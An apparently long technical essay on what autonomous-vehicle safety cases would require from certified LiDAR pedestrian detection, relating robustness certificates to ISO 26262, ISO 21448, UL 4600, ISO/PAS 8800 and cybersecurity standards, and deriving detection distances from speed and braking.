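# What an autonomous-vehicle safety case would require from certified 3D perception

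## The safety case, the LiDAR detector and the certificate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Many industries have long asked for one before a hazardous system goes into service. The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, also take a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

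Much of the difficulty in writing a safety case comes from perception, which turns sensor readings into a list of nearby people, vehicles and objects. Perception relies on machine learning, and it has no complete specification to test against because no engineer can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like to a laser scanner. Researchers have therefore looked for stronger evidence than test results. One candidate is a certificate, which is a proof or statistical guarantee that a detector's output on one sensor frame stays within stated limits when the frame changes in stated ways. A certificate can be mathematically sound but guarantee a different property from the one the safety case needs.

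### Claims, arguments and evidence

In safety engineering, an argument is a set of connected claims that together establish one overall claim, with evidence supporting the lowest-level claims. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives roughly this definition. Here is an invented example about brakes.

- Claim: on a dry road, the car's brakes slow it at 6 m/s² or more.
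- Argument: the test cars braked at least that hard in every trial, and the trials used tyres and road surfaces no better than those the car will meet in service.
- Evidence: records of 200 full stops, and a survey of tyre wear and road grip in the town where the car will operate.

A sceptical reader should question the middle line, asking, for example, whether anybody tested a fully loaded car or considered the paint on a pedestrian crossing. Without that line, the records are numbers with no stated connection to safety. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, a 2025 paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles, holds that it is no longer enough for manufacturers to collect the documents that standards demand, and that somebody has to explain how the evidence bears on safety.

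Engineers usually draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. A rectangle holds a "goal", which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which briefly describes the reasoning for dividing a goal into the smaller goals beneath it. A circle holds a "solution", which refers to an item of evidence. An oval marked with an A holds an assumption, a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Another symbol records the context in which a claim applies.

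In this notation, a strategy cannot point directly to a solution. The diagram for the brake example therefore has the overall claim at the top, a parallelogram below it ("argument from track tests to service conditions"), and two more rectangles below that. One states what happened on the track. The other states that the track was at least as hard on the brakes as the town will be. This second claim, which people tend to leave out when they skip the drawing, needs its own circle.

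The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that diagramming an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) does not make it true. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that the notation gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) takes a partial remedy from the computer scientist John Rushby, which is that every step inside the argument should be deductive, so that the upper claims follow strictly from the lower ones. Generalising from test results then happens only where evidence supports the lowest claims, so a reviewer knows where to look for it.

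### From a laser sweep to the brakes

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their return. A full sweep produces a point cloud, which contains many thousands of points in three dimensions. A frame is one point cloud together with the detector's output for it. Suppose some of the pulses in a sweep reflect off a pedestrian 35 m ahead.

The detector, usually a neural network, takes the point cloud and returns a variable number of boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then discards the boxes whose score falls below a threshold and removes overlapping duplicates. The tracker compares the remaining boxes with those from earlier frames and joins them into objects with positions and speeds. A typical tracker confirms a new object only after several matching detections, since a single box may come from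 a stray reflection. It also keeps a confirmed object through a few frames without a detection.

The list of tracked objects is the core of what Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, call the world model. The perception pipeline, which runs from sensor through detector to tracker, produces this list. The planner uses the world model to compute a path and a speed, and if the car has to slow down, a command goes to the brakes. In a car built this way, the planner cannot respond to a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

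Hoss and colleagues mention several possible errors in that list, including a road user whose speed is underestimated, a road user who is missing, and a pedestrian who is classified as a cyclist. The missing road user matters most here. A miss, or false negative, is a frame in which the detector fails to find an object that is present. A false positive is a detection of something that is not there. It can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may get hit from behind.

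Whether a detection counts as a miss depends on how closely its box must match the true position. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume shared by the detected and true boxes divided by the total volume they cover. The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If a pedestrian's true box is 60 cm wide and an otherwise identical detected box is shifted 20 cm to the side, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. A strict matching rule would count that frame as a miss, even though a car that braked for the misplaced box would be responding correctly.

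Recall is the share of objects present that the detector finds:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{objects found}}{\text{objects found} + \text{objects missed}}$$

A recall figure means little without the range and conditions under which it was measured. For example, if a detector finds 792 of the 800 pedestrians within 20 m in a test set and 140 of the 200 farther away, its overall recall is 93.2%. But its recall is only 70% beyond 20 m, where a fast car has to start braking.

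Recall also doesn't measure how misses are distributed over an encounter, the sequence of frames in which the vehicle approaches one pedestrian. Suppose two detectors each have 95% recall. The first misses each pedestrian in one frame out of twenty, at random, and a decent tracker will cover most of the gaps. The second detects nineteen out of twenty pedestrians in every frame but never detects the twentieth, perhaps because of an unusual coat, so it is certain to leave that pedestrian off the planner's list for the whole encounter.

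### What a certificate guarantees

*LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making image detectors harder to fool, describes certificates as formal guarantees that a prediction stays stable within a specified perturbation set. A full statement of such a guarantee includes a frame, a perturbation set, an output property and a confidence level. All four appear in *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which certifies detectors in a driving simulator, including some that combine a camera with LiDAR.

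The frame is one recorded input. Huang and colleagues used an image, a point cloud or both, with a vehicle ahead. The perturbation set contains the changes to that frame that the guarantee covers. They rotated the vehicle by up to 30° either way and, separately, varied its distance between 10 and 15 m. The output property is what must remain true of the detector's output under all of those changes. They used two such properties. One was that some box for the vehicle keeps a confidence score above a threshold, usually 0.8, and the other was that the box keeps at least a given IoU with the true one. The confidence level was 95%. A certificate for a pedestrian would have the same four parts.

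In symbols, for a frame $x$ with perturbation set $S(x)$, a detector $h$ and an output property $P$, the certificate asserts that

$$P(h(x')) \text{ holds for every } x' \in S(x).$$

Unlike a test, a certificate holds for every case in its range. A tester might rotate the vehicle by 5°, 10° and 15° and find that the detector detected it each time. The certificate also covers 7.3° and the worst angle in the range.

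*LipSSD* lists three ways to guarantee an output for infinitely many inputs: formal verification of the network, limits on how sharply the network can respond to a change in its input, and randomised smoothing. Huang and colleagues used randomised smoothing to build a detector that returns the median (or another quantile) of the original detector's outputs on many copies of the frame, each with random noise added.

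For the point cloud alone, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\varepsilon$ the size of the change to the frame, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared displacements. By this measure, moving one point by 1 m counts the same as moving 10,000 points by 1 cm each. If $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the noisy copies of the changed frame look much like those of the original, which limits how far the median score can drop. It cannot fall below the score at quantile $\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$ among the noisy copies of the original, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a change half the size of $\sigma$, that is the 31st percentile. So if the 31st percentile on the original frame is above the threshold, the median is above it on every frame within that distance, and those frames don't need to be tested individually.

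Rotations move too many points for one such bound to be enough. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the range of angles into small steps and combined the bounds, using an assumption about how the sensor data change between neighbouring angles. They checked this assumption by experiment, and in a GSN diagram it would belong in an oval marked A.

The guarantee has a confidence level because no one can compute those percentiles exactly. The method estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies, and an unlucky sample can produce a false guarantee. At 95% confidence, this happens at most one time in twenty. The confidence level does not measure how often the car detects pedestrians, and a guarantee from formal verification would not need one because formal verification involves no sampling.

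Detectors are harder to certify than classifiers, which put a single label on an image. As *LipSSD* points out, a detector outputs a varying number of boxes, class scores and coordinates, followed by thresholding and duplicate removal. A certificate has to hold after all these steps. In practice, it covers only one frame and one detector, and anyone using it as evidence should account for that narrow scope.

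A certificate for one frame does not cover the next sweep, a tenth of a second later, unless the new frame happens to lie inside the original perturbation set. By then the car is closer and the pedestrian's legs have moved. A guarantee about IoU also requires the true box, which exists only for labelled frames, so certificates of this kind describe test data.

A certificate for a smoothed detector does not apply to the plain network inside it, and retraining the network means computing the certificates again. A vehicle could in principle run the smoothed detector on the road, but *LipSSD* cites a method that needed 2,000 passes through the network for one smoothed detection. At ten frames a second, that is 20,000 passes a second.

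Certified recall is the share of objects present in a test set that the detector is certified to find under every change in the perturbation set. Since that set normally includes the unchanged frame, certified recall cannot exceed the detector's ordinary recall on the same frames. It does not limit false positives, so a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would have excellent certified recall.

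### A car, a street and a pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian steps out ahead of a car on a town street. The numbers below are illustrative round figures and don't describe any particular product.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s |
| Frame rate | 10 frames a second, so 1.4 m of travel per frame |
| Detections needed to confirm a track | 5 frames |
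| Further delay before the brakes act | 0.5 s |
| Braking on a dry road | 6 m/s² |
| Braking on a wet road | 4 m/s² |

They are close to what researchers have used. Salay and colleagues worked through a case with PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR detector, at the same 10 frames a second, in a car limited to 40 km/h with emergency braking of 2.86 m/s². The hazard was a stopped car ahead that the system was already tracking. The tracker would drop the stopped car only after nine misses in a row, and braking then had to lapse for about five more frames before a crash became unavoidable, so they put the minimum for a crash at 14 missed frames.

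The tracker cannot compensate for missed detections of the pedestrian who steps out, because it has not yet established a track. Each miss before the fifth detection delays braking by at least one frame, in which the vehicle travels 1.4 m.

Suppose the builder of this car has a set of labelled LiDAR frames with pedestrians in them, and certificates for many of those frames. Each certificate directly supports the claim that the detector would still have found the pedestrian in that recorded frame if the points had moved a little. The safety case must also show that the detector finds pedestrians in some stated share of frames on this town's streets, wet or dry; that five detections arrive early enough in nearly every encounter; and that the car stops before it reaches the person. Which of these claims about the car do the certificates support?

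## What the automotive standards ask of a perception component

The automotive standards classify perception failures by cause, even when the result is the same. Suppose a car fails to brake because the pedestrian ahead is missing from the planner's list of objects. If a memory fault altered some of the detector's weights, the cause is a malfunction. If every part worked as designed but a wet black coat returned so few laser pulses that the detector's score fell below the threshold, the cause is a functional insufficiency. If somebody at the roadside fired a laser into the sensor, the cause is an attack.

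ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. Anyone who uses a certificate has to decide which of these causes of harm it is evidence about. Two more documents each cover more than one cause. UL 4600 sets requirements for the safety case as a whole, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. All five are voluntary until a law or a contract makes them binding.

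### ISO 26262: malfunctions

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, applies to hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. Engineers list the hazards at the level of the whole vehicle and rate each one by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a driver could regain control. The ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). A driverless car's failure to brake for a pedestrian at 50 km/h would probably get the top rating on all three scales, including the one for control because nobody is at the wheel, and therefore ASIL D. Every requirement that engineers derive from the hazard inherits this level, including those on the detector's software.

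ISO 26262 sets a numerical target for random hardware failures, which at ASIL D is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. It sets no such target for software, so ASIL D does not translate into a maximum error rate for the detector. According to Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, the principle for software is that if engineers develop it rigorously enough, the remaining risk from its failures will be acceptable. They counted 83 recommended or required methods in the edition then in force, from coding guidelines to integration tests, and the strength of each recommendation depends on the ASIL. The resulting safety case traces each hazard through safety goals and requirements to the verification and test results.

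Verification in this scheme means checking each stage of the design against the stage before it, so the first stage has to be a complete specification. A brake controller's specification might state the brake pressure for every pedal position, covering infinitely many cases in a single line. No comparable specification exists for "pedestrian", which is a large part of the reason for using machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set can't replace the specification, because it is finite, may not represent the road, and often contains few dangerous situations. Training can't count as verification either, because it fits the network to those same examples.

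The other obstacle is that reviewers cannot read a neural network the way they read code. To estimate the effect of each obstacle, Salay and Czarnecki weighted every verification and testing method by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends it, then calculated what share of the total weight would still be usable.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
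| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

The percentages depend on the authors' judgement of which methods apply, so I would not rely on the exact values. The authors also give no figure for a component with both problems, such as a LiDAR pedestrian detector.

A certificate supplies a small part of the missing specification. Salay and Czarnecki suggest partial specifications as a way to reduce the problem. "The detector still finds this pedestrian when the points move by less than ε" is an exact statement about infinitely many inputs, and proving it is verification in the ordinary sense. Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists formal verification among the methods for checking software units. It recommends the method at ASIL C and D, but even at those levels does not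 give it the stronger grade, "highly recommended". A developer could therefore submit a formal proof under Part 6 as written, but would still have to explain which safety requirement the proved property comes from.

A certificate could also show that the detector tolerates a particular sensor fault. Suppose a drifting clock in the LiDAR makes every range reading 3 cm too long. Under the measure that Huang and colleagues used for point clouds, a 3 cm shift of 10,000 points has a size of 3 m (√10,000 × 0.03 m), so a certificate for arbitrary displacements up to 0.5 m by the same measure would not cover it. The developer would do better to certify the detector against the range error, treated as a single quantity between 0 and 3 cm.

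Many carmakers buy their perception software, and the supplier may not know which car the software will go into. Hoss and colleagues suggest that the "safety element out of context" procedure in ISO 26262 might help. The supplier develops the component against assumed requirements, and the carmaker later checks the assumptions against the real vehicle. A supplier who delivers certificates this way should list the perturbation set among the assumptions, along with the sensor model and its mounting height.

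### ISO 21448: functional insufficiencies

A car with no faults can still fail to recognise a pedestrian. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, addresses hazards of this kind. The functional insufficiency behind such a hazard can lie in the specification, for instance if nobody thought to include people in wheelchairs, or in performance, as when the sensor returns too few points from a pedestrian 60 m away.

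ISO (2022) describes how an insufficiency leads to harm. A specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates the insufficiency. The component then produces a wrong output, which may cause the vehicle to behave hazardously, alone or combined with wrong outputs from other components. In the earlier example, the wet coat is the triggering condition and the detector's weakness with sparse returns is the insufficiency. The wrong output is a run of missed detections, and the hazardous behaviour is driving on without braking. Whether anyone is hurt also depends on the rest of the scenario, such as whether the pedestrian steps back.

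The introduction to ISO 21448 gives lack of robustness to "sensor input variations" as one example of what can cause hazardous behaviour, and adds that this cause is particularly relevant to machine learning. Robustness evidence is therefore clearly relevant to the standard, but the developer ultimately has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer first sets an acceptance criterion for each hazard, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. The developer then looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and changes the design or restricts the system's use where its response is not good enough. Validation targets are then set to show that the system meets the criterion. If the criterion allows one hazardous failure to brake per million kilometres, for example, a suitable target might be 3 million representative kilometres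 without one. Assuming a constant failure rate, a car whose rate was just above the limit would have about a 5% chance of passing.

ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe the goal as evaluating and reducing the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. The standard has a separate clause for evaluating each kind. The clause on known scenarios includes sensing verification, where a certificate fits most easily.

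Suppose the developer has identified wet clothing as a triggering condition and found that it removes up to 20% of the laser returns from a pedestrian. A certificate could show that the detector still finds the pedestrian in a recorded frame, whichever returns are missing, up to that limit. If this holds for 900 of 1,000 recorded frames, the developer has a guarantee for those 900. For the risk argument, the developer still needs to know how often people wear wet clothing in the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. The developer also needs to know what happens in the other 100 frames and whether 20% is the correct limit.

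Unknown scenarios are harder to address, because someone has to define the perturbation set before computing a certificate. Still, the set can cover causes that nobody foresaw. If a new raincoat fabric removes 15% of the returns and changes nothing else, the certificate above still applies. It does not apply to a pedestrian carrying a mattress, because the mattress changes the pedestrian's outline in the point cloud. A developer who claimed that certificates reduce the risk from unknown scenarios would need evidence that unforeseen events on the road usually change the point cloud in ways the perturbation set covers.

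Failed certificates are also useful. If certification fails mostly for children seen from the side, engineers know where to look for triggering conditions. But they shouldn't record each failure as an insufficiency, because many methods use conservative bounds and may fail to certify a frame where the detector is robust.

### UL 4600: the safety case itself

Unlike traditional UL safety standards, UL 4600 evaluates products through a safety case, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard covers only vehicles that operate without human supervision (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023), so a developer cannot rely on an attentive driver to fill gaps in perception.

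The standard specifies topics and claims that the safety case must address and leaves the developer considerable freedom in how to support them. Hoss and colleagues examined the version voted on before the first edition. That version had separate sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. One claim was that perception performs acceptably, and the developer had to support it with at least the false negative and false positive rates. Other relevant metrics were optional.

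Certified recall could be one of those other metrics. Say a detector finds 96% of the pedestrians in a test set and has a certified recall of 81%. Its false negative rate on the unchanged frames is 4%, and, barring statistical error in the certificates, no combination of changes within the perturbation set can raise it above 19%. A reviewer learns more from both figures than from the 4% alone. But the developer must still report false positives separately and argue that 4% or 19% is acceptable for this car.

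UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether claims in the safety case still hold once the vehicle is in use. For example, a safety case might claim that the tracker confirms nearly every pedestrian before the car is within 30 m. An indicator could count the pedestrians confirmed later than that. If the count passes the threshold, the claim is false as written, even if nobody has been hurt.

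An indicator can also test the assumptions behind a certificate. If the safety case assumes that rain removes at most 20% of a pedestrian's returns, the developer could estimate the actual loss using data from vehicles in service and compare it with that limit. If rain removed 35%, the certificate would still be mathematically valid, but it would no longer support the claim about rain.

### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for the learned component

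ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full international standard. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards and starts from the safety requirements they assign to the AI system. ISO explains in the introduction that AI is too varied, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure acceptable risk, so the document focuses on how to build an assurance argument for a particular project.

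*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, sets out many of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. These requirements suit certificates better than anything in the older standards.

The developer has to define the input space, the range of inputs for which the component must work. Hawkins divides this definition into a semantic part, which describes the world, and a syntactic part, which describes the data. For a LiDAR detector, the semantic part might specify town streets, pedestrians of all sizes and rain up to 5 mm an hour, and the syntactic part might specify a point cloud of up to 120,000 points with ranges between 1 m and 100 m. Most certificates use perturbation sets from the syntactic part, because changes to any 20% of the returns are easy to state mathematically and rain up to 5 mm an hour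 is not. The safety requirement usually comes from the semantic part, so someone must also show that the specified rain produces only those changes in the data, which a proof about the network cannot do.

Next the developer refines the safety requirements into ones that engineers can check on the component. Suppose the vehicle team requires the detector to find pedestrians within 40 m in that rain. One refined requirement could be that it still finds a pedestrian when any 20% of the returns from that person are missing. Under PAS 8800, each refined requirement must trace to a requirement on the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency. The developer must also justify that the refined requirements are reasonable for the purpose, which here includes explaining how the rain relates to missing returns. A certificate can then help verify the refined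 requirement.

The developer must also report to the vehicle team if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space. Certificates can supply this information. The detector in the example might have certificates for nearly all test frames with pedestrians within 25 m, but for few of those with pedestrians between 25 and 40 m. Knowing this, the vehicle team could lower the car's speed in rain or add radar. The report should distinguish a missing proof from a demonstrated failure, because between 25 and 40 m, tests may have found real misses for some pedestrians and none for others.

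Certificates cannot replace testing under PAS 8800. According to Hawkins, developers must test both the integrated AI system and any components they can test alone, with pass and fail criteria for each component test. They must also provide evidence that gives confidence in the absence of unintended functionality. A robustness certificate adds little to this evidence, since a detector can be stable while misclassifying litter bins as pedestrians.

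The standards also require engineers to identify differences between the development environment and the vehicle and evaluate their effect on safety. For example, engineers often shrink a network before installing it in the car, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. As after retraining, the safest course is to recompute the certificates for the version that will run in the car.

Hawkins's example, a stop-sign detector, includes evidence from DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification. BSI has thus published at least one example of a PAS 8800 argument that uses formal verification. However, DeepCert was designed for image classifiers, so the example does not show how to certify a detector's full output.

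The assurance argument brings this evidence together. PAS 8800 gives it a separate clause, which covers categories of evidence and the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and an annex with an example structure. The draft of that annex (ISO, 2024) includes "assurance claim points", where an author attaches a further argument for trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A certificate needs several of these points, because its reader has to believe that the verification software is free of serious bugs, that the verified network is the one in the car, and that the perturbation set matches the requirement. The PAS 8800 clause on confidence in software tools is relevant to the first of these assumptions.

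### Natural variation and deliberate attack

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. Attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard. ISO 21448 does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, but its definition of misuse excludes use intended to cause harm. The scope of PAS 8800 includes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and does not mention attacks. A certificate against an adversary therefore belongs first in the cybersecurity argument, while a certificate against weather, posture or sensor noise belongs under ISO 21448 and PAS 8800.

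The mathematics of a certificate is the same whether a change is natural or caused by an attacker, but the chance that the change causes a miss can be very different. Suppose a pedestrian produces 40 laser returns. There are about 77 million ways to remove eight of them. If the detector misses the pedestrian for only 100 of these patterns, and rain removes returns more or less at random, rain will almost never cause a miss. An attacker who can select which returns to suppress needs only one of the 100 patterns.

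Rain and deliberate attacks therefore call for different evidence. A detector might find the pedestrian in 97% of frames when points are removed at random, while a certificate against every possible removal holds for 70%. For rain, the 97% is more informative, provided that the simulated removal resembles real rain. The 70% is a valid lower limit but may be far too pessimistic. In the cybersecurity argument, the 97% is of almost no use because an attacker does not choose points at random, and the developer can rely on 70% at most.

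ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to identify what an attacker might try to achieve, trace the steps of each attack, rate its feasibility and potential damage, and decide how to treat the risk. A certificate can support the claim that a particular attack fails, but the developer must also show that the attacker cannot go beyond the perturbation set, for example by adding false returns as well as removing real ones. For the SOTIF argument, the developer must instead estimate how often natural conditions produce changes of each size and how often those changes fall outside the set.

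A developer who offers one certificate for both purposes therefore has to justify its perturbation set twice, once with measurements of natural conditions and once with an analysis of attackers. Even if both justifications succeed, a bug in the verification software would undermine both arguments, so a reviewer should not count them as independent support for the vehicle's safety.

The SOTIF and cybersecurity teams may also both overlook a physical attack. Suppose somebody leaves an oddly shaped cardboard object beside the road to make the detector miss pedestrians. The SOTIF team may exclude this because it is deliberate, and the cybersecurity team may exclude it because nobody has broken into an electronic system. The safety case should therefore name the team responsible for such attacks.

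### Editions in force and the position of regulators

Several of these documents are under revision, so anyone starting a safety case in late 2026 should record which edition each claim refers to. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force. On 3 March 2026 ISO recorded the revision of Part 1 at stage 20.60, an early stage reached when comments on a working draft close. In *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), a post on what to expect from the third edition, UL Solutions said the edition would probably be published in 2027. It also predicted that the new Part 6 would be better suited to machine learning and that the edition would include guidance on training data. The forecast is nearly three years old and comes from a company that sells safety services, and the final text may differ.

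ISO lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as current but due for revision. ISO's catalogue entry for the second edition, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, shows that the project is at its first stage and still excludes cybersecurity threats. The most recent edition of UL 4600 in ANSI's store in June 2026 was the third, from March 2023.

PAS 8800 will change more. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication. On 7 October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define terms and concepts for a full ISO 8800 series. A second part will contain the general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle, and later parts are to refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. A separate technical report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been in preparation since June. The 2024 document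 remains the one to cite until the new series appears.

ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of whole automated driving systems. ISO describes the standard's Annex B as an application of PAS 8800 to automated driving, so a developer can use the annex to connect the requirements on a detector with those on the vehicle. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, gives a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks in any industry. It helps a developer state a robustness property precisely and choose a method to prove it, but it does not specify how robust a pedestrian detector must be.

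Regulators are moving towards safety cases, as in the UN forum's rules of June 2026, which bind manufacturers only in countries that apply them. This shift does not make the standards above law. An earlier UN regulation, for automated lane keeping on motorways, relied more on prescribed tests. Hoss and colleagues report that a technical service chose the details of those tests, which included detecting pedestrians near the edges of the sensor's field of view. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document their safety concept and undergo an audit of their safety management. The US federal guidance that Hoss and colleagues reviewed left manufacturers to follow and document their own safety processes.

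BSI's *BS ISO 21448* (2022) says that UN vehicle regulations will "potentially" cite ISO 21448, which would make it a means of compliance with type approval. This possibility does not show that any regulator requires the standard.

None of these standards or regulations requires a certificate for a perception component. ISO 26262 comes closest by recommending formal verification of software units at its two highest integrity levels, but that is one method among many. A developer may therefore leave certificates out of a safety case, but a developer who includes them has to explain which claim they support.

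| Standard | What the developer has to show | Possible role of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Malfunctions cause no unreasonable risk, and development was rigorous enough for the ASIL | Formal verification of a partial specification, or proof that the detector tolerates a stated sensor fault |
| ISO 21448:2022 | The remaining risk from functional insufficiencies meets the acceptance criteria in known and unknown scenarios | Evidence about a known triggering condition, and a guide in the search for others |
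| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | The safety case supports its claims, including acceptable perception performance | An additional metric beside the false negative and false positive rates |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | The AI system meets its refined safety requirements, with any exceptions reported to the vehicle team | Verification of a robustness requirement, and a record of where in the input space the proof holds |
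| ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | The developer has identified and treated the risks from attacks | Evidence that an attack fails as long as the attacker stays within the perturbation set |

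## How far away and how often a pedestrian must be detected

Under the standards, the developer decides how far away a pedestrian detector must work and how often it may fail. The distance can be calculated from the car's speed, its brakes and its software's reaction time. The permitted failure rate is harder to justify, and some published figures are taken from earlier papers rather than calculated for the car in question.

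### From speed to distance

Suppose a pedestrian stands in the car's path. The tracker first has to confirm the pedestrian, which takes a time $t_{\text{confirm}}$, and the planner and brake system then add a delay $t_{\text{delay}}$. The car keeps its full speed $v$ during both. It then brakes at a constant deceleration $a$, which takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$. The detections therefore have to begin at a distance of at least

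$$d = v\,(t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{delay}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

For the car on the town street, $v$ is 13.9 m/s and $t_{\text{delay}}$ is 0.5 s. Its tracker needs five detections, which span 0.4 s. A pedestrian may also come into view just after a sweep has passed and go undetected for almost 0.1 s until the next one, so $t_{\text{confirm}}$ is 0.5 s even if the detector misses nothing. The car travels 13.9 m before it starts to slow. Braking takes another 16.1 m on a dry road and 24.1 m on a wet one, for totals of 30 m and 38 m.

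| Speed | Required distance, dry road | Required distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m | 17 m |
| 40 km/h | 21 m | 27 m |
| 50 km/h | 30 m | 38 m |
| 60 km/h | 40 m | 51 m |
| 70 km/h | 51 m | 67 m |

Doubling the speed from 30 to 60 km/h roughly triples the distance, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

These distances are hard to interpret without their assumptions. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar formula to separate nearby pedestrians from distant ones in camera images. It gives 22 m for 30 km/h, where the table gives 14 m on a dry road. The 22 m assumes a slippery surface that allows braking of only about 2.9 m/s², and it includes 4 m for the length of car between the rear axle and the front, plus 2 m of clearance. The distances in the table start at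 the front bumper and include no clearance, so the car would stop with its bumper touching the pedestrian.

### When the pedestrian moves or steps out late

A pedestrian walking along the road towards the car at 1.5 m/s covers 5 m in the 3.3 s the car needs to stop on a dry road. This raises the required detection distance from 30 m to 35 m on a dry road, and from 38 m to 45 m on a wet road.

The detector must cover a wider area because pedestrians cross the road. At 50 km/h, a car that does not brake reaches a point 38 m ahead in 2.7 s. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 4 m, and a child running at 4 m/s can cover 11 m. The detector therefore has to find people who are still on the pavement, and the planner has to predict which of them will cross.

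*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) judges the danger to each pedestrian by assuming the worst case. It calculates every position that the car and the pedestrian could reach, then takes the earliest time at which the two regions overlap. In an earlier version of the method, a pedestrian right beside a slow car could appear to be in no danger, because a slow car can reach few positions. The 2024 version therefore combines the overlap time with distance, giving the time twice the weight.

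On a bend, distance along the car's path is more useful than distance in a straight line. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) measures the braking distance along the predicted path, then limits the monitored area to what a front-mounted LiDAR can see. This is a sensible area for testing a detector, but it leaves out the space behind parked vans, where some pedestrians come from.

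Suppose somebody steps out from behind a van 20 m ahead. Even if the detector finds the person in every frame, the car has only 6 m left for braking and hits the person at 39 km/h on a dry road. Better recall cannot prevent this crash. The car has to pass the van more slowly, and solving the distance formula for speed shows how much more slowly. With a sight distance $s$ and a total reaction time $t$,

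$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2as}.$$

With a sight distance of 20 m, the car may drive at up to 38 km/h on a dry road and 33 km/h on a wet one. With 10 m, the limits are 23 km/h on a dry road and 21 km/h on a wet one. The safety case therefore needs a speed requirement on the planner as well as the detection requirement.

NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, by Waymo's report, sustained minor injuries. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If it braked at 6 m/s², it needed at most another 0.6 m to stop. At 17 mph, a car travels that distance in less than the 0.1 s between LiDAR frames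 in the running example. This estimate relies on Waymo's account and an assumed braking rate, but it suggests that a slightly lower approach speed would have avoided the collision.

### Recall has to be a curve over range

Missing the pedestrian in one frame at 70 m hardly matters to the car in the example. On a dry road, it has 28 more frames before it reaches 30 m, and a tracker that tolerates gaps needs to detect the pedestrian in only five of them. At 25 m, a tracker that has already confirmed the pedestrian will carry the track through a missed frame. If it has not yet confirmed the pedestrian, the car can no longer stop in time, and every further miss raises the impact speed.

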